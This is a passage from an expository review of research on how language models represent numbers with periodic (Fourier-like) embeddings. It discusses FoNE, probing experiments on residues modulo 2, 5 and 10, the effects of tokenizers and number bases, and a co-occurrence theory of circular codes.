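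These results show that a network can learn exact arithmetic from a periodic code with no separate linear component for size. They also show that the embeddings don't need their own waves of period 2 and 5, although the network's layers may build them from the period-10 circle.

It is harder to say how much of the saving comes from periodicity. FoNE also puts the whole number into one token, while both rival methods split it, so a network using them has to learn which digits line up and how to carry between tokens. FoNE also computes each vector from a formula, so a six-digit number that never occurred in training still gets a meaningful vector, but any formula for numbers would have that advantage, periodic or not.

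The comparison with Llama 3.2 1B doesn't isolate the effect of the waves either, because Fu and colleagues found that the last digit can already be read from that model's embeddings. Their finding also qualifies one of Zhou and colleagues' reasons for developing FoNE, that learned number embeddings mainly reflect how common each number is. That description fits Fu and colleagues' LSTM embeddings much better than Llama's.

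### Limits of a purely periodic code

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* sets out criteria for encoding a number in one token and concludes that neither FoNE nor xVal is suitable. xVal is an earlier method that multiplies one trainable vector by the value of the number. FoNE does meet at least one criterion, that all numbers have codes of equal length, because the cosine and sine of the same angle always form a vector of length 1. In xVal, the vector for 900 is nine times as long as the one for 100.

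The paper also notes that addition becomes a simple, local operation in a sinusoidal code. The network can rotate each circle without information from the others. Multiplying decimals doesn't work this way. The numbers 0.5 and 1.5 have the same position on the circle of period 1, but multiplying them by 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0.75, which have different positions. To find the right position, the network has to combine several circles. FoNE's perfect score on multiplication shows that a network can learn to do this for numbers of the sizes Zhou and colleagues tested, but the code helps less than it does with addition.

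Later work has added a size code to the waves. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) computes waves with periods from 0.001 to a trillion from the number's absolute value, |x|. A small neural network adds a vector based on log₁₀(|x| + 1) as a rough signal of scale, and another vector marks the sign, since the waves are identical for 5 and −5. Apart from the sign, this is the same combination of size and circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in pretrained models.

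### Spikes with and without readable digits

FoNE and the GPT-2 experiments compare models that have periodic embeddings with models that lack them or have to learn them. Fu and colleagues instead compare two models that both have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

The first model was the transformer they had compared with the LSTM, and it was pretrained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used the same text but replaced every number token with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. A sentence about a century might then mention 37 years instead of 100, but 100 would be as common in the whole text as before. Because the number frequencies have spikes, both models' embeddings had them too. But a linear probe could separate residue classes only in the first model's embeddings, and it stayed at chance on the second's.

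Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and tracked their accuracy and loss on 5,000 test examples. The model pretrained on normal text learned much faster on both tasks.

Spikes in the embeddings are therefore not enough to give a model this head start. The result fits the idea that separable residue classes make addition easier to learn, and Fu and colleagues write that such classes "could imply better downstream performance". But random replacement removes far more information than the last digit. The second model could not learn from its text that 108 is larger than 107, which words tend to go with which numbers, or how the parts of a long number such as 108,350 relate. Its attention and MLP layers had also never processed meaningful numbers, and fine-tuning started from those layers as well as from the embeddings.

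The swap that Zhou and colleagues made in GPT-2-small could separate these explanations. A researcher could copy each embedding table, and nothing else, into one of two identical untrained networks, freeze the tables, and train both networks on the same sums. Any difference in learning would then come from the tables. Some of that difference could still be due to size, so the researcher would also have to remove the fitted waves from the better table.

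The networks should also start from several random seeds. Fu and colleagues found that training on addition alone can produce periodic embeddings in a network that starts untrained. This happens reliably when numbers span several tokens, but not reliably when each number is a single token, as in the GPT-2 experiments. A network that starts without periodic embeddings may therefore acquire them, so its embeddings need checking both before and after training.

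## Where the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from

Fu and colleagues looked for the source of the periodic code by pretraining small models and changing one factor at a time. They started with the transformer from the LSTM comparison. It has about 300 million parameters, uses Llama 3's tokenizer and has a kappa of 85.4% for the last digit.

### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues first kept the model and the optimizer fixed and hid different kinds of information about numbers.

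Two of the changes keep the text the same but restrict which tokens the model can connect. The first cuts each sequence of 1,024 tokens into segments containing at most one, two or eight number tokens, with each cut midway between two numbers. Attention works only within a segment, so with one number per segment the model can never relate two numbers. The second cuts the sequence into short windows of fixed length. With a window of 2, the model can connect a token to at most the one before it.

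The other two changes keep every word in place and replace the numbers. The swap replaces a sequence's numbers with numbers that appear consecutively in other documents, kept in their original order. Random replacement, also used in the fine-tuning comparison, preserves only how common each number is.

| Training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| Eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
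| Two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | Chance |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survive every change, even random replacement, so token frequencies are enough to produce them. The frequencies could do this because these models also use the embedding table as the output matrix. If 100 is more common than 101, its row in the table has to produce a higher score on average. The rows therefore reflect how common each number is, and those frequencies already have the spikes.

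The last digit is readable only when numbers fit both the words and the other numbers around them. The swap keeps the numbers in a natural order but makes them unrelated to the surrounding words, and kappa falls to 28.8%. With one number per segment, only the words provide context, and kappa is 45.0%. Neither source alone brings kappa close to 85.4%. The words seem to matter more, since even windows of 2 tokens, which give a number a single correct neighbour, produce a better result than a long document with the wrong numbers.

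Parity is more robust than the full digit. With one number per segment, kappa for parity is still 85.9%, compared with 96.1% for the unchanged text. The model mainly loses the distinctions between digits of the same parity.

The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the changes have side effects. Limiting the numbers in a segment also shortens the context, since a segment ends before the next number begins. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1995 into 199 and 5, so a limit of one number token would cut that year in two. The swap can also put unrelated words between the two pieces of a year. Both results may therefore underestimate what a model could learn from the remaining information. Kappa still rises steadily as segments are allowed more numbers and as windows get longer, which supports the main inference.

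### Architecture, optimizer and time

Fu and colleagues then trained on the unchanged text again and varied the network and the optimizer. Besides the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, they trained Mamba-2, another network with a running memory.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

These are again kappas for the last digit. Muon is a recent optimizer for the weight matrices inside a network's layers. It gives better results than AdamW for the first two networks and slightly worse results for Mamba-2. The Muon runs still trained the embedding table with AdamW, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs, so the choice of optimizer seems to affect the embeddings mainly through the layers above them.

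The LSTM stayed at chance despite its strong spikes. Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that build a word's vector from the words that occur near it, reached 29.3% and 27.1% on the same text. The transformer did better than both even when it saw one number at a time. Fu and colleagues conclude that predicting the next token extracts more information about the last digit than these older methods do.

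In the transformer, the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the probe's accuracy both grew smoothly from the start of training. Nanda and colleagues' small networks instead memorised their training sums first and much later switched abruptly to a general method, a change known as grokking. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since a language model continually trains on new text while the small networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of sums.

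### Training on addition alone

Training on sums alone can also produce periodic embeddings. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on only sums, using 3 billion tokens, two random seeds and both optimizers. The loss counted only the models' predictions of the answers, not of the questions.

In the first task, the numbers had up to nine digits and spanned up to three tokens. Every run developed sharp spikes, and the probes for moduli 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Fu and colleagues also fitted a probe that places each embedding on a circle and picks the nearest of ten evenly spaced points. It predicted the last digit of unseen numbers with 84% accuracy.

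The second task used only numbers and sums up to 999, so each was a single token. The spectrum varied with the seed and the optimizer. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the circular probe got 11% right, barely better than guessing. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed suddenly generalised after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the model trained from the other never did better than chance on new sums.

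Fu and colleagues explain the contrast by the arithmetic that each token requires. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, each token of the answer is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000

where a_i and b_i are the matching tokens of the two numbers and γ_i is the carry, 0 or 1. For 700 + 600, for example, the token is 300 and a 1 carries over. Circles suit this task because 300 and 1,300 share a position on every circle whose period divides 1,000. A code for size would need an extra step to subtract the 1,000. Sums that stay below 1,000 never wrap around, so they are equally consistent with addition modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or with no modulus at all.

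The two tasks also differ in their data. Only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum up to 999, and each pair appeared roughly 1,000 times in training, while sums of nine-digit numbers hardly ever repeat. A further test trained two models on six-digit sums and changed only the tokenizer, which removes much of this difference. The model with three-digit tokens developed the spikes and the readable digits, and the one with six-digit tokens developed neither. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, although a six-digit tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, and each appears far less often in training.

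These results narrow Zhou and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that pretraining is crucial for adding with Fourier features. They based it on GPT-2 models that learned addition from scratch, with every number a single token. Fu and colleagues also found that training on sums alone does not reliably produce periods 2, 5 and 10 when each number is a single token, but it does when numbers span several tokens. A model can therefore learn these periods from pretraining on text, or from addition alone if its tokenizer splits numbers into several tokens.

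### Why these periods and not others?

Addition modulo 1,000 explains why a network would use circles, but not why their periods are 2, 5 and 10. Any wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps wraps correctly, including one with 7 cycles and a period of about 143.

Fu and colleagues argue that addition modulo 1,000 pushes the embeddings towards high power at the harmonics of period 1,000, and hence towards some power at every period that divides 1,000. The second step doesn't follow, because with 1,000 numbers the harmonics of period 1,000 are all the available waves. Their total power is therefore the total variation among the embeddings, which could be high with no power at period 10.

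The way a tokenizer splits numbers may explain why models favor these periods. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 1234 into 123 and 4. If the addition models used the same grouping, many answers would end in a one-digit token, which is the sum modulo 10. To add 1234 and 56, a model would also need the last digit of the token 56. Fu and colleagues don't test this.

They do test whether the number base matters, by training on six-digit sums written in base 10, 15 and 16:

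| Base | Moduli that a probe can read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The periods therefore vary with the base rather than being fixed by the network. In base 15, the last digit determines a number's remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, just as in base 10 it determines those modulo 2, 5 and 10. Models learning the divisors of their base would explain both results, but not the result in base 16, where the spikes fell at arbitrary periods even though 2, 4, 8 and 16 all divide 16.

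To explain this exception, Fu and colleagues use the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 10, a network can work out the last digit's remainders modulo 2 and 5 separately and combine them. A remainder modulo 15 likewise splits into remainders modulo 3 and 5. A remainder modulo 16 has no such split, because 16 is a power of a single prime. The remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 are nested, so a number's remainder modulo 8 already determines its parity. They infer that none of these three remainders is useful enough for a network to learn.

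This argument shows that smaller moduli can't replace modulus 16, but they could still be useful. In base 16, as in base 10, the parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum without any carry, and knowing that parity rules out half of the 16 possible last digits. So the theorem alone doesn't explain why modulus 2 would be absent in base 16.

The argument also conflicts with the explanation based on tokens. If each token is a sum modulo 1,000, the theorem splits that modulus into 8 and 125. It can't split 8 further because 8 is a power of 2, like 16, yet parity is perfectly readable in base 10. The same problem arises in base 15 if tokens there also have three digits, since 15³ = 3,375 splits into 27 and 125. The theorem would fit better if each token were a single digit, but Fu and colleagues don't say how they grouped the digits in bases 15 and 16.

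A network can add in base 16 without representing parity. With three-digit tokens the modulus is 16³ = 4,096, and waves that make 5, 701 and 1,203 turns in 4,096 steps are enough to identify the answer. Each of these waves averages to zero over the even numbers and over the odd numbers, so a linear probe like Fu and colleagues' would stay at chance for parity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* supports this possibility. It describes small networks trained on many moduli, including powers of 2 such as 64 and 256. The modulus had little effect on what the networks learned, and they used a handful of frequencies that need not divide it.

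Arbitrary periods are therefore an ordinary outcome of modular addition, and it is bases 10 and 15 that need explaining. The theorem may be part of that explanation, because short periods that together identify the last digit are a convenient choice. But the evidence favoring it over the simpler rule about divisors comes from one base, and Fu and colleagues discuss the spectrum and the probes for that test, not how well the model learned to add. Bases 8 and 9 would be a useful check because both are powers of a single prime. The explanation would fail if base 9 made modulus 3 readable.

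### Circles from co-occurrence

A mathematical theory of circular codes comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. It starts from how often two words i and j occur near each other, P_ij, compared with how often they would do so by chance, P_i·P_j:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

Methods such as word2vec in effect find the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors, and use them as the coordinates of the word vectors.

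Suppose that for the twelve months M_ij depends only on the time between them, so that January goes with March as often as June goes with August. Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always waves, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. Up to a constant factor, month n gets the coordinates

√λ_k · cos(2πkn/12) and √λ_k · sin(2πkn/12), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

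where λ_k is the strength of wave k in the curve that relates co-occurrence to distance. For months and years this curve falls roughly exponentially. Slow waves are then the strongest, and the months lie close to a circle. An open-ended sequence such as the years from 1700 to 2020 gives a bent line with smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues confirmed both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

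The theory accounts for the size code of numbers better than for their spikes. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of an open-ended sequence, but they don't test the whole numbers. Suppose that co-occurrence among 1,000 numbers falls exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 steps between them, and that the sequence closes into a loop to keep the calculation simple. The wave of period 1,000 has more than 2,500 times the power of the wave of period 10. The power at period 10 differs from that of its neighbours in the spectrum by only about 2%, so there is no spike there.

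A spike in the spectrum requires bumps in the curve of co-occurrence against distance. If numbers 10, 20 or 30 apart occur together more often than numbers 9 or 11 apart, the extra co-occurrence adds power at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The theory allows for such a curve, but it also requires 53 and 63 to have the same normalized co-occurrence as 50 and 60. This is doubtful because writers favor round numbers. Dividing by P_i·P_j corrects for how common 50 and 60 are, but not for phrases like "50 to 60 people", in which one round number makes another more likely. Special years cause a similar problem, since the curve of the year embeddings has visible kinks at the two world wars.

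A weaker symmetry would be enough for numbers. If co-occurrence stays the same when both numbers increase by 10, the co-occurrence table still has eigenvectors that depend only on the last digit. Karkada and colleagues' formulas don't cover this case. Using them to predict the height of each spike would require counts of how often pairs of numbers occur together.

They also erased all information about which months occur together, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words still indicate the season, since "ski" tends to appear near December and "beach" near August. In the same way, the transformer that never saw two numbers in one segment could still learn much about the last digit from the surrounding words. But the theory describes only pairs of words. Word2vec and PPMI, which learn only from pairs, reached a kappa of less than 30%, so much of what the transformer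 learns about the last digit may depend on longer contexts.

Gemma 2 2B's vectors for years also have a period of 10, which the theory doesn't predict. The vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar, and Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits every number into digits.

Even where the theory works best, it explains only how a model stores a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months across layers at the token that names the month, but the model adds months with its base-10 waves.
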